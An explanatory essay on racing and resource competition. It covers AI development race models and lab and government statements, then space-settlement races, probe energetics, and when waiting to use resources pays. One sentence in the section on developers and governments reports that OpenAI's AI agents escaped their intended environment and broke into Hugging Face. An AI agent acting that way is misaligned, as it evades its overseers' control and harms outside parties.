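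Hiding progress makes restraint harder in this middle range, because a firm can secretly build a lead before its rival responds. An outside inspector who reveals unreleased technology can therefore make both firms safer. Armstrong and colleagues don't find this benefit because the teams in their model choose safety only once and can't punish one another later.

Sharing discoveries is different from revealing how far ahead one is. In Gan's model, labs that immediately publish everything they learn slow to the pace that is best for them as a group, because none can get ahead. Gan accepts that real labs publish late, keep some findings private and may help foreign rivals by publishing.

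### How realistic are the assumptions?

Losers of a race can run risky tests too, not just the winner. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this makes everyone less careful, because each state's own precautions protect it less. If the winner and loser contribute equally to safety and enmity is 0.9, states that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, take 45% fewer precautions, provided they were already taking less than full precautions. But finishing second is often worth a lot, which in the model of Armstrong and colleagues means lower enmity and less risk.

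The models also assume that a disaster harms everyone. This is reasonable for an engineered disease while people live on one planet, but much less so for settlements many light years apart. Suppose a thousand settlements each have an independent 0.1% chance of being destroyed each year. After a thousand years, about 370 would remain on average, the chance of losing all of them would be almost zero, and the survivors could resettle the others. Distance doesn't protect against races that take place before anyone leaves, or against disasters that can spread to the settlements.

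Finally, safety may not always slow progress. If customers prefer reliable products, companies may compete to be safer. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his company has tried to start such a "race to the top". But he now thinks that investing in safety isn't enough and that companies must also slow down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing could undermine safety research because it leaves less time to study each generation of AI and draws people and computing power towards making AI more capable.

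In Gan's main example, three racing labs go from AI that can automate programming to AI that outperforms top human experts in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. If the labs all followed a rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, the transition would take 69 months and the risk would fall to about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and aren't Gan's estimates of the real risk. The benefit of waiting also depends on his assumption that a year of safety research cuts the later hazard by almost two thirds. If the danger came only from having AI and didn't grow with its capability, going slower would increase the risk.

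### What AI developers and governments say

Many AI developers say that competition makes it harder to be careful. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if necessary. In September, Amodei wrote that a race driven by commercial incentives could make AI's risks more acute. Sharma (2026) reports in *From AI race to AI brakes* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported his call to slow down.

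Governments have mostly treated rivalry as a reason to go faster. President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's *Global Times* newspaper called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. On 29 September, six American AI and chip companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Gan points out that the accord doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

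These statements are only moderate evidence that rivalry changes what companies do, because leading companies might benefit from rules that hold back their competitors, as some critics of a slowdown have warned. Competition also didn't stop OpenAI from pausing some development after its AI agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

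### Can the hazard keep falling while rivals compete?

Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that rivals will be most careless about modest risks. In the example above, a hazard of 4% a year is too low to make the firms slow down, but it gives a 55% chance of disaster within 20 years. The firms accept this risk because they care only about their own profits. They would be more careful if they also counted the harm to everyone else. More patience alone wouldn't help, because when the hazard is constant, the 5% and 10% thresholds don't depend on how much the firms care about future profits.

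If people react to large dangers but tolerate small ones, the hazard could fall quickly at first and then level off, as in the last row of the first table. The remaining hazard would be low enough for humanity to get through the next few centuries, but the risk would accumulate and prove fatal over millions of years.

The thresholds would fall if rivals had less to gain from further progress. If top speed changed profits by only a hundredth as much as in the example, a hazard of 0.1% a year would be enough to end permanent racing. A civilisation that had invented nearly everything useful might therefore become very cautious about the few that remained. It would also have fewer dangerous steps left to take.

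But existing weapons could still cause a catastrophe, and rivals might keep them ready because they don't trust one another's promises. They could reduce this risk too, by improving safeguards or spreading out until no single war could reach everybody. Spreading out takes a long time, however, and rivals with nothing left to invent could still take risks to claim territory first.

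## Would a race to settle space burn most of what it wins?

Nobody owns the stars, so unless people agree on some other rule, each star will go to whoever reaches it first. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) used economics and natural selection to predict how settlers would behave in such a race. The paper doesn't show that they would use up most of the universe, as its title suggests, although this might happen in other ways.

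### Hanson's wave of settlers

In Hanson's model, useful resources are concentrated at "oases", such as stars, with almost empty space between them. A seed lands at an oasis and grows into a colony, which later launches seeds of its own. The first seed to land keeps the oasis, because it would be hard to enforce property rights against settlers moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. Everyone has the same technology, which has stopped improving. Settlers want different things, and nobody can make them all behave alike.

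If the race lasts long enough, only the descendants of the fastest settlers will be left at the outer edge of settlement, because anyone who stopped to enjoy an oasis will have fallen behind. Hanson can therefore predict what happens there without knowing what most settlers want.

A colony that launches N seeds can expect this many to survive the trip:

G = N/A

Here A is the number of seeds a colony must launch for one to arrive on average. N rises if the colony waits longer and builds up more resources, and A rises with distance. If G is below 1, the line of colonies dies out. If G is above 1, a colony could launch a little earlier or aim a little further and still have enough descendants to continue the line. Those descendants would pull ahead and become the new edge. So G must be exactly 1 at the edge, which means that on average only one seed from each colony survives.

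Suppose a colony takes 100 years to build 1,000 seeds, which fly at half the speed of light, and 90% of the seeds still in flight are lost every 10 light years. Settlers who hop 10 light years at a time have 100 surviving seeds per colony and advance 10 light years every 120 years. Settlers who hop 30 light years lose 999 of every 1,000 seeds, but they advance 30 light years every 160 years, which is more than twice as fast. After 10,000 years they are about 1,000 light years ahead. Hopping 40 light years would be faster still, but only one colony in ten would have a surviving seed, and the expansion would soon stop.

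Colonies would also devote a lot of resources to making seeds tougher. If one seed in a trillion survives a trip, doubling the distance a typical seed can travel raises the odds to one in a million, and doubling it again raises them to one in a thousand.

Hanson's 2008 book chapter *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* describes life in this race. Colonies at the edge spend almost nothing on luxuries and don't care what happens to an oasis after their seeds have left. Settlers who fall behind find the best oases taken, so they stay longer at each stop and send out more seeds, which travel more slowly. If competition has been intense, they also gamble, giving up a safe middling speed for a small chance of catching up.

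Settlers sometimes wait before leaving, though, because a colony whose economy is still growing quickly can launch many more seeds a little later. Hanson finds that, in several versions of the model, the winning settlers launch only after local growth has slowed. On this view, the people who eventually dominate the edge would not be the first to leave the Solar System.

### How much does the model say they would burn?

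Hanson shows that, under his assumptions, settlers at the edge would put nearly everything they can *quickly* use into further expansion. He doesn't estimate what share of an oasis's total resources that would be, and his equations are consistent with almost any share.

In the example above, suppose each colony makes its seeds using only the light of a star like the Sun. A century of sunlight is one hundred-millionth of what the Sun will emit over its life of about 10 billion years. The settlers would need roughly 500,000 years to cross the Milky Way. Even if they used all the galaxy's starlight throughout the crossing, they would use only about 0.005% of the lifetime total. If each colony could instead turn its entire star into energy within a century, the settlers might use up everything.

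Hanson predicts a great deal of unused material behind the edge of settlement. To explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens, he suggested that a wave of settlers might have passed long ago, leaving "large quiet regions with vast unused resources". Few settlers would stay behind, and those who did would be trying to catch up with the edge instead of starting slow projects. Abandoning a galaxy also loses value, since nobody would use its starlight. But anyone who stayed or came back could still use what was left, whereas burnt fuel can't be used again.

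The model also depends on many generations of settlers, because natural selection can't work without them. At 30 light years per hop, crossing the Milky Way takes more than 3,000 generations. Settlers who could aim directly at every star in a galaxy would need only one or two generations, and the wishes of whoever launched the first ships would then matter far more. Hanson rules this out by assuming that no seed can quickly and reliably travel a million light years in one voyage. He claims only that there is at least a 5% chance that his assumptions, taken together, apply well to at least 5% of our descendants.

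Another assumption is that nobody stops the race early. While the economy near Earth is growing fast, richer and more advanced expeditions could overtake settlers who broke the rules. Once growth slows, catching them becomes much harder. If enough settlers with different aims are already moving away quickly, nobody behind them can threaten or reward them effectively.

### The price of speed

Sandberg approaches the question through physics instead of natural selection and works out how much energy a race could use. He assumes the rivals have reached the limits of technology and can turn matter entirely into energy.

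Launching a ship of mass m at speed v takes energy (γ − 1)mc², where c is the speed of light and γ, the Lorentz factor, is 1/√(1 − v²/c²). As v approaches c, γ grows without limit, so a ship can always use more energy to go faster but can never reach the speed of light.

Suppose a group has a stock of matter R. It makes a fraction f of this into probes and burns the rest to launch them. The energy available is (1 − f)Rc², and launching the probes takes (γ − 1)fRc². Setting the two equal gives

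γ = 1/f

A group with a fixed stock of matter has to launch fewer probes of a given mass if it wants them to travel faster. If it burns half of its matter, γ is 2 and the probes travel at 87% of the speed of light. If it burns 99%, γ is 100 and they travel at 99.995%, but it has only a fiftieth as many.

It gets less and less for its energy as speed increases. Here are the figures for a trip of a billion light years, ignoring the expansion of the universe:

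| Lorentz factor | Share of light speed | Travel time (million years) | Launch energy (γ = 2 is 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86.6% | 1,154.7 | 1 |
| 10 | 99.5% | 1,005.0 | 9 |
| 100 | 99.995% | 1,000.05 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 99.99995% | 1,000.0005 | 999 |

Going from 2 to 10 saves about 150 million years. Going from 10 to 100 takes eleven times the energy and saves about 5 million years. Going from 100 to 1,000 saves about 50,000 years, and beyond 1,000 no amount of energy could save more than another 500 years.

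These diminishing returns don't end the race by themselves. If the first to arrive keeps the galaxy, losing by a day is as bad as losing by a million years. Extra speed stops being worthwhile only when the lead it gives is small compared with the random variation in arrival times. Suppose collisions, faulty engines and other accidents make arrival times vary by about a thousand years. A probe with a Lorentz factor of 1,000 would then almost always beat one with 100. Raising the factor from 1,000 to 10,000 would gain only 495 years, which might not change the winner.

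Rivals could race to that point without using much of the universe, because the number of places to go is limited. On Sandberg's figures, the matter in one solar system could send more than 5,000 tonnes of probes towards each of 10^22 stars at 96% of the speed of light. He also considers a Lorentz factor (γ) of 100 million, at which radiation left over from the Big Bang would begin to create new particles when it hit the probe. Launching at that speed takes about 100 million times as much energy as launching at γ = 2. If one solar system is enough for the slower launch, 100 million are enough for the faster one, which is no more than about 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way.

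### Braking, dust and heat

A probe also has to stop when it arrives. If it brakes with its own engine, it has to carry the fuel, and the launch has to accelerate that fuel too. Even with a perfect engine that turns fuel into light, the probe must weigh 3.7 times as much as its payload at γ = 2, about 20 times as much at γ = 10 and about 200 times as much at γ = 100. Delivering the same payload at γ = 100 instead of γ = 10 therefore takes about 110 times the launch energy, compared with 11 times if the probe carried no braking fuel.

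Less efficient engines need far more fuel at high speeds. By Sandberg's formula, a fusion rocket braking from γ = 2 would need to weigh about 64,000 times as much as its payload. On the longest trips, the expansion of the universe slows a probe without any fuel, but the probe then arrives later and can't reach as far.

Even counting the fuel needed for braking, speed alone wouldn't use up much of the cosmic endowment. With perfect engines, sending the same payloads at a Lorentz factor of 100 million would take the mass of about 5 × 10^15 solar systems. That is about five millionths of the number of reachable stars, even by the lowest estimate.

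Dust may set a lower speed limit. Sandberg assumes that a probe can survive hitting a grain only if the impact has less energy than the bonds holding the probe together. To survive hitting a 2.5-microgram grain, a probe as strong as diamond must weigh at least 3.4 kilograms at γ = 2, 31 kilograms at γ = 10 and about 340 kilograms at γ = 100. A 30-gram probe couldn't safely exceed 13% of the speed of light. Heavier probes and shields can raise the limit, but they take more energy to launch.

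Thin gas between the stars also limits a probe's speed, because it hits a fast probe like a beam of protons and heats it. Sandberg calculates that a cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at a Lorentz factor of about 12. A long, thin probe could get to about 96. A civilisation that found something tougher than ordinary matter might go faster, but otherwise the race for speed seems likely to stop at a Lorentz factor of 100 or less. At that limit, every serious competitor could travel equally fast, and any extra energy would have to go into something else.

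### Why nearby resources matter so much

When two groups start from the same place at the same time and can see what the other is doing, the richer one can outrun the poorer one everywhere. The poorer group might still win by surprise, either by leaving early in secret or by collecting more resources before the main race.

Sandberg gives an example in which one group uses 80% of a solar system's resources to reach a destination 200 light years away in 240 years. Its rival can reach only 55% of the speed of light, so it would take about 360 years. But if the rival first settles nearby stars and pools their energy for the final trip, it can arrive in 214 years. To win, it must collect energy for at least seven years but no more than forty, or it will start too late. The richer group could prevent this by taking the nearby stars first.

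A civilisation alone in the universe would probably collect extra fuel too, so some of this resource use isn't waste. A probe launched once at half the speed of light can travel 1.24 billion parsecs (a parsec is about 3.3 light years) before the expansion of the universe stops it getting any further. If it stops every billion years to collect fuel and accelerate again, it can travel 2.31 billion parsecs, which puts more than six times the volume within reach.

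Such distances also leave plenty of time to prepare. On a billion-light-year trip, waiting a year is worthwhile if it raises the probe's speed by about a billionth of the speed of light. Sensible rivals might therefore all wait until technology stops improving. The weaker group has the most reason to launch early, since it expects to lose if everyone launches at the same time.

If starting resources decide who wins, the fiercest competition may come before anyone leaves for other stars. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* describes a contest to build a Dyson swarm, a vast set of solar panels orbiting the Sun. The panels would power mines and factories that made more panels, so a small head start could become decisive. In its example, a rival that began four years late would need $40 billion to catch up with one that started with $500 million. Rivals could also shade one another's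 panels by building ever closer to the Sun, which is wasteful in the same way as an arms race.

That contest would directly waste only a negligible share of the cosmic endowment, but it might leave one group so far ahead that no other group could compete with it to reach other galaxies. The essay treats continued competition between the stars as a failure, partly because of the expected conflict and wasted resources, but a single early winner could create other dangers.

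People might also race against aliens, with whom they couldn't agree on rules beforehand. Sandberg shows that if civilisations appear at random, the best regions to aim for are about as far away as the typical distance between civilisations. Closer regions are safe but small, and rivals will probably have taken most of the regions further away. If civilisations are so rare that the expansion of the universe will separate them before any can meet, people have no aliens to race against.

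### Collecting fuel on the way

The essay *Relativistic Colonization* reaches a much gloomier conclusion than Sandberg's, because its probes never need to stop. They collect matter as they fly, use it to copy themselves, and carry whole societies that work on ways to go faster.

Probes that multiply on the way to a galaxy would have an advantage over ordinary ones. An ordinary probe that lands at the centre of a galaxy 100,000 light years across needs about 50,000 years to spread through it. A fleet of multiplying probes that leaves 10,000 years later, but arrives across the whole galaxy at once, would reach most of the stars first.

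To use matter that is nearly at rest, the fleet has to accelerate it to the fleet's speed by throwing other matter backwards. Later fleets would find the discarded matter harder to use because it is moving the wrong way. The first fleet therefore gains even more, so everyone wants to be first. The essay's author fears that rivals would burn a large share of the reachable universe, perhaps most of it, as rocket fuel.

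One reader objected that accelerating so much matter would slow the probes down, and that going from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light takes far more energy for little gain. The faster probe needs about 3.5 times as much energy and arrives 9 million years sooner for every billion light years travelled. That is a very long lead over a rival, even though it is less than 1% of the journey time.

The objection about gathering matter is stronger. The author replies that probes could stop occasionally to refuel and still average more than 90% of the speed of light. But a fleet that stops for fuel can burn only what it collects before its rivals get too far ahead. The author doesn't calculate that amount and is unsure how much usable energy would be left in the exhaust.

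### Can settlers with other goals keep up?

Hanson's settlers use almost all their resources to expand, because those who use them for enjoyment fall behind. A thought experiment tests whether people who care about other things would be pushed out. In it, two civilisations start expanding at the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with happy people, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible.

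The Eudaimonians can race just like the Locusts and build their happy societies later. Their probes already need a great deal of memory for navigation, engineering and artificial intelligence. Instructions about what to do after the race might take up a billionth more memory and slow the probe by a trillionth. Over 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year and arrive about four days late, which would matter far less than accidents along the way.

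The part of the universe that anyone can reach is finite, and the race ends long before a handicap of a trillionth matters. In an endless universe, even a handicap this small would eventually let the Locusts get ahead, surround the Eudaimonians and claim nearly everything beyond them.

The Eudaimonians also have less and less reason to burn resources as unclaimed galaxies run out, and no reason to race once they settle the last one within reach. Locusts behind the edge might keep burning resources for tiny advantages. They might dismantle a solar system to build rockets with one chance in ten trillion of reaching the edge, or turn clusters of galaxies into telescopes to help the leaders travel very slightly faster.

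Hanson accepts that patient settlers could keep a large share of the unburned resources if they controlled a large share of the edge at the start. But they would have to compete as hard as everyone else and leave their oases alone until those oases were too far behind the edge to affect the race. He thinks this would take a lot of foresight and self-control.

Giving a machine that kind of patience may be easier than finding a person who has it. Computers can compare several copies of their instructions and correct errors, so a probe's goals needn't mutate as genes do. Somebody would still have to choose those goals before launch and pay for the expedition. People might be more willing to support a project that would lead to good lives than one that would lead only to more probes.

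The argument is a good reason to doubt that pure expanders would inevitably take everything. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Paul Christiano, 2019) discusses a more general version of it, in which a group can keep its share of influence by copying its rivals' strategies. But copying the Locusts means burning as much fuel as they do while the race lasts. If each side gets half of the galaxies and the Eudaimonians burn a tenth of theirs, 45% of the endowment goes to happy societies. If they have to burn nine tenths, only 5% does.

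### More ships instead of faster ones

Once every ship travels at the speed limit, a group can still improve its chances by sending more ships, which Sandberg calls "lottery tickets". If two groups aim at the same star and every ship is equally likely to arrive first, this is the raffle version of Tullock's contest.

Adding ships doesn't have the diminishing returns that adding speed does. If two groups have sent the same number of ships and one doubles its fleet, its chance of winning rises from a half to two thirds, whether it started with ten ships or ten trillion.

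A simple game shows how much two groups might burn. Each owns half of one galaxy, and they compete for a second galaxy of the same size. Group A burns an amount a of its own galaxy on ships, B burns b, and each wins a share of the new galaxy in proportion to what it burned. A ends up with

0.5 − a + a/(a + b)

A keeps burning until the last unit burned wins just one unit in return, which happens when b/(a + b)² = 1. The two groups are identical, so they burn equal amounts. Setting a = b gives 1/(4a) = 1, so a = 0.25. Each group burns half of what it owns, and together they burn half of the first galaxy, or a quarter of the two galaxies combined.

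They then split the second galaxy equally, as they would have if neither had burned anything. Each ends up with 0.75 of a galaxy instead of 1. Unlike Hanson's model, this game specifies what share is lost, and that share is large.

How much the groups would lose over many rounds depends heavily on how far their ships can travel. Suppose they look only one round ahead and can spend what they won earlier. If each round adds a thin layer of new territory, they burn half the value of each layer to win it, and eventually lose half of everything. If each round doubles the radius of the settled region, the new territory is seven times as large as all the territory before it. The groups would burn more than they have if they could, so they burn everything they hold, which is only an eighth of the total after the round.

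Adding rivals greatly increases the loss only when hops are short. With a hundred rivals, the loss would be about 99% if each layer were thin enough, but it would still be an eighth if the radius doubled with each hop. If ships could fly directly from the Solar System to every reachable galaxy, the rivals would have only one solar system to burn. Long-range ships might therefore prevent more waste than having fewer rivals would.

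The game also assumes that more ships bring a larger share. That makes sense if luck affects each ship separately. But if a whole fleet is late because it left a year after its rival, adding a trillion ships to it won't help. The game doesn't allow the groups to agree on a split either.

Extra ships could also matter after arrival. A group that arrives second might send warships to take a new colony before it can defend itself, so the first group would send escorts. Hanson expects that even a moderately developed oasis could defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need. If so, rivals would fight mainly over very young colonies, but they might still send large numbers of ships to fight briefly over a very valuable system.

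### How quickly could anyone burn a galaxy?

In the game, settlers can use the resources of half a galaxy immediately. Real settlers would first need to extract the energy and use it to build ships, and they might not have much time before the race moved on.

Suppose two groups settle neighbouring systems, and both want a target 10 million light years away. The first leaves immediately with a Lorentz factor of 10, while the second stays to collect more fuel. Even if the second group's ships travel at almost the speed of light, they must leave within about 50,000 years to arrive first. If the first group's Lorentz factor is 100, they must leave within about 500 years.

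A star like the Sun emits about 1/200,000 of its lifetime's light in 50,000 years. Settlers who relied on starlight would therefore burn only a tiny share of their galaxy, however strong their incentive to burn more. Faster rivals would leave them less time to collect fuel.

Settlers could burn far more if they had a quicker way to use matter. Taking a star apart using only its own light is slow. The Sun would need tens of millions of years to emit enough energy to lift all its matter out against gravity. Dropping some of that matter into black holes would release much more energy, which could speed up the dismantling. If settlers could process whole stars this way within a few centuries, the galaxy game would become much more realistic.

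The danger depends on several conditions holding at once. Ships must be good enough to reach new territory but not good enough to reach nearly all of it directly. Settlers must be able to use up stars quickly, and sending more ships must keep improving their chances. Nobody has shown that advanced technology would meet all these conditions, but physics doesn't clearly rule it out.

One researcher who had thought Hanson was probably right cut his credence in severe waste to about 30% after looking into the question. He was persuaded by the small gains from extra speed, the need for shielding, the difficulty of using up a star quickly, and the possibility of reaching a whole galaxy in one or two hops. But he thinks rivals might still waste a great deal by sending more and more ships to fight over each new system. He based the 30% on judgement rather than a model, and he regards the arguments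 on both sides as weak.

Sandberg also doubts that the race itself would waste a significant share of the universe, but he doesn't think it would be safe to let people settle space however they like. Once groups are far enough apart, they can no longer enforce agreements. If they leave without good rules, they may still have enough fuel to build almost anything but use it much too soon.

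## Could rivalry make resources be used too early?

Two oil companies drilling into the same field each have a reason to pump as fast as they can, because oil that one leaves in the ground may come up through the other's well. Both might earn more by pumping slowly, but neither can save oil it doesn't securely own. Rivals in space would face the same problem if they could take one another's stars, and they might have far more to gain from waiting.

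### Grab or wait

Suppose two parties share a stock worth 1, which grows by half if both leave it alone. They then split 1.5, so each gets 0.75. Here is what one party gets, depending on what both do:

| | Rival waits | Rival grabs |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.75 | 0 |
| Grab | 1 | 0.5 |

Each does better by grabbing, whatever the rival does, so both grab, and together they get 1 instead of 1.5. Unlike rivals in an arms race, they enjoy everything they take, but they lose the growth that would have come from waiting.

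If the stock instead grows tenfold, waiting together gives each party 5, which beats the 1 from grabbing alone. Waiting is now an equilibrium, but so is grabbing, because a party that expects its rival to grab still does better by grabbing. Waiting has the higher expected payoff if the rival has more than a one in nine chance of waiting. In general, if the stock grows by a factor of g, the chance must be above 1/(g − 1), which is close to zero when g is enormous.

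With more rivals, each has to be more trustworthy, because a single rival that grabs resources early ruins the plan for everyone. If each of a thousand rivals independently has a 99.9% chance of waiting, there is a 37% chance that they all do. With a million such rivals, the chance is less than one in 10^434.

Even enormous growth may not make waiting worthwhile if a rival can seize the stock just before anyone uses it. Suppose the stock grows by 10% a year from 1 to 10, when both parties plan to seize it. Each then expects to get 5. But a party that moves a year early gets all 9.1. Knowing this, its rival plans to move a year before that, when the stock is worth 8.3. The same reasoning leads both back to the first day, when they get 0.5 each. This reasoning fails only if the stock more than doubles between one chance to seize it and the next.

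A thief who could hold the stock safely would still let it grow, so theft would only change who owns it. If the thief can't hold it safely either, consuming it is the only way to benefit from it, and the growth is lost.

### What patience might be worth

In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) estimate that a civilisation could do up to 10^30 times as much computing with the same energy if it waited for the universe to cool. They use computing as a rough measure of value because thinking, experience and knowledge all involve processing information.

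Their estimate rests on Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature of whatever absorbs the waste heat. In principle, a computer can do most of its work without erasing anything. But it has to erase bits when it corrects errors or clears memory for reuse, so a civilisation with finite energy can erase only a finite number of bits.

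The coldest place to send waste heat is usually the sky. Radiation left over from the Big Bang keeps it at about 3 kelvins, so erasing a bit today takes at least 2.9 × 10^−23 joules. This radiation gets colder as space expands. In about 1.4 trillion years it will fall below 2.67 × 10^−30 kelvins, the temperature of a faint radiation that the accelerating expansion itself produces, and the sky can't get any colder than that. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit will then be 2.6 × 10^−53 joules, about 10^30 times less than today. By this reckoning, the Earth's mass could power more computing in the distant future than the whole observable universe could today.

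A civilisation that believed this would claim territory quickly, before the expansion of the universe put it out of reach, and then stay dormant until the universe had cooled. Sandberg and colleagues call this aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer, and suggest it might explain why astronomers see no aliens. Waiting would waste little fuel, because stars turn only a small fraction of their mass into light.

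The full 10^30 is very optimistic, because computing produces heat and keeps a civilisation warmer than the sky. Here is the gain at several working temperatures that Sandberg and colleagues discuss:

| Working temperature (kelvins) | Why a civilisation might run at this temperature | Gain over 3 kelvins |
|---|---|---|
| 7.6 × 10^−6 | It must use up a supercluster of galaxies before its protons decay | 400,000 |
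| 10^−8 | Below this, quantum effects cause more errors than heat does | 300 million |
| 2.67 × 10^−30 | It is as cold as the sky will ever be | 10^30 |

They describe 10^−8 kelvins as more realistic than the coldest case, in which a civilisation the size of a supercluster would need about 10^17 years to radiate away the heat from erasing a single bit.

### Does early use really lose anything?

In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019), Bennett, Hanson and Riedel object that a civilisation needn't send its waste heat into the sky. They argue that the basic resource is negentropy, a measure of how far a system is from its most disordered state. One bit of negentropy can be used to erase one bit of information at any temperature.

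An engine running between two identical blocks, one at 400 kelvins and the other at 100, can power a computer as it erases bits and push the resulting disorder into the colder block. This can continue until both blocks reach 250 kelvins. The number of bits erased depends on the initial difference between the blocks, not on the temperature of the sky. Today's universe is full of such differences, so a civilisation could use them now without giving up anything later. It "eats the seed corn", as Bennett and colleagues put it, only if it releases its waste heat into a sky that is still warm.

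Waiting starts to pay once a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has brought it all to the same temperature. The only difference left to exploit is then the one between that matter and the sky. If the matter is at temperature M and the sky is at T, the number of bits it can erase is proportional to

M/T − 1 − ln(M/T)

With matter at 6 kelvins and the sky at 3, this comes to 0.31. If the civilisation waits until the sky is at 0.003 kelvins, the figure rises to about 1,991, or 6,500 times as much. A civilisation that starts at once and keeps going as the sky cools gets almost nothing beyond the first 0.31, because its matter cools too and is never much warmer than the sky.

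So a gain of around 10^30 might still be possible, but it isn't a reason to sleep now, because the figure is what a civilisation loses by dumping heat into a warm sky, whatever else it does in the meantime. Bennett and colleagues are also unsure that waiting would bring any gain in a more realistic model, since insulation leaks and matter exchanges heat with the sky more and more slowly as the radiation thins out.

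Rivalry could still cause the loss, because the careful methods are slow. Bennett and colleagues note that computers also lose negentropy to a kind of friction, and that halving the time a step takes doubles this loss for that step. *Slysh haloes* (2026), a paper on detecting the waste heat of alien computers, makes a similar distinction: small, hot machines get the most computing per second from a given mass, while cold ones get the most total computing from a given amount of energy. A civilisation trying to out-think a dangerous neighbour would choose speed, even if it knew this would reduce the total computing it could ever do.

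The objection also implies that rivals would have more to fight over. A civilisation could use ordinary matter to build sealed boxes that trap some of the background radiation, then use that radiation to absorb waste. Even lukewarm, inert matter that nobody would burn for fuel would therefore be worth taking.

### How safe would a store have to be?

Suppose a civilisation has a store of resources that would be worth 10^30 times as much in 1.4 trillion years. Its value would double about 100 times, or once every 14 billion years. Rivals who could attack more often than that would be like the two parties who each try to seize the stock a little earlier than the other. They would also know roughly when the wait would end, because the sky would stop cooling then.

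Even a small yearly risk of losing the store matters, because the rival has to hold back for over a trillion years. In the simple game, a one in 10^30 chance that the rival waits is enough to justify waiting. If the risk of loss is one in a billion each year, the chance of keeping the store that long is only about one in 10^608, and the civilisation should use everything now. If the risk is one in 100 billion, the chance is about one in a million, and waiting is still much better for anyone who cares only about the expected amount of computing. The break-even risk is about one in 20 billion a year.

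That is a very high degree of safety, but the expansion of the universe could make the requirement less strict. If all the danger came from other galaxy clusters, it would end once the expansion had cut them off, after about 120 billion years by an estimate that Sandberg and colleagues cite. The break-even risk during those years would then rise to roughly one in 2 billion a year. Rivals in the same cluster would remain a threat for much longer.

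A sleeping civilisation would also need guards. Sandberg and colleagues suggest leaving machines awake to repel invaders, keep newcomers from using up resources and stop the civilisation's own members from starting to use them early. The guards would have the usual home advantage, but attackers could converge on one point from all directions, with a force that could grow with the square of the time they had to gather it. Threatening to destroy the stored resources might deter attackers who wanted to take them, but not those who wanted them destroyed.

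The owner could also use half of its store now and save the rest, an option the game leaves out. It would then be guaranteed something today and give up only half of the later gain. Anyone who feared theft but couldn't estimate the risk would probably do something like this. Using some early is therefore sensible insurance, and most of the loss comes from believing that saving anything is pointless.

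### Is matter worth more in one black hole?

In the mailing-list post *the ultimate refrigerator*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (1997) suggested that advanced civilisations would live near black holes to keep their computers cold. Hanson replied that cold wasn't the real advantage, since a given amount of negentropy can be used to erase the same number of bits at any temperature, and Wei Dai (1998) came to agree. But Hanson also thought black holes were by far the largest source of negentropy, because a black hole's entropy grows with the square of its mass. A black hole with twice the mass can hold four times as much disorder, and so four times as much of a civilisation's waste.

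Wei Dai later used this to argue that rivals who divide up the universe aren't dividing a fixed total. In *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*, he was answering the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had suggested that the total would be mostly fixed for people who care about the long run if AI systems had the goals their makers intended. Wei Dai's counterexamples included war, the race to settle space, and black-hole negentropy, where value grows faster than resources.

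If two rivals each have one unit of matter and make separate black holes, each gets 1² = 1, for a total of 2. If they pool their matter, they get 2² = 4. A hundred equal rivals who stay apart get 1% of what they would get by pooling their matter, even if they never fight or spend anything on arms.

Pooling would also give them more reason to make a deal. Suppose one has three units and the other has one. They get 9 and 1 separately but 16 together, which a standard method of fair division would split into 12 and 4, so both gain. But force also becomes more tempting, because the larger party would gain 7 by taking the smaller one's matter, while the smaller one would lose only 1. And whoever ended up controlling the shared black hole could refuse to let the other use it.

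The squared law is standard physics, and the amounts of entropy are huge. Opatrný and Richterek (2012), in *Black hole heat engine*, calculate that turning the Sun into a black hole would create about 10^14 times as much entropy as the Sun has produced by shining. Supermassive black holes already hold most of the entropy of the observable universe, according to *Dark Energy, Anthropic Selection Effects, Entropy and Life* (2010). It is less clear that anyone could exploit this, or that they would need to share.

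Pooling creates more room for waste but no more energy. Opatrný and Richterek describe an engine that runs between two black holes until the smaller one disappears. With two equal holes, it can turn at most 29% of their combined mass into useful work. If energy were the scarce resource, doubling the matter would only double its value.

The process is also very slow. In one of their examples, the engine runs between a black hole as heavy as the Sun and a much smaller one as hot as the Sun's core. It produces less than 10^−14 watts and would take about 10^39 years to finish. In *Re: the ultimate refrigerator* (1997), Wei Dai calculates that a shell at 1 kelvin around a black hole with the Sun's mass could dispose of 6.5 × 10^23 bits a second. That is faster, but the hole is at only 60 billionths of a kelvin, so heat that enters it at 1 kelvin carries less than a ten-millionth of the disorder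 the hole could have absorbed. A civilisation in a hurry would therefore get only a tiny part of the squared gain.

The cold future sky would eventually absorb waste heat better than a black hole. A black hole as heavy as the Milky Way would be at about 6 × 10^−20 kelvins, which is 20 billion times as hot as the sky will be. Rivals would not have to share a black hole to use the sky, and a hundred of them, each with a secure store of resources, could together get as much from the sky as a single owner could. Wei Dai made a similar point in 1997, noting that a patient civilisation in an ever-expanding universe might do better to hoard its matter than to turn it into black holes.

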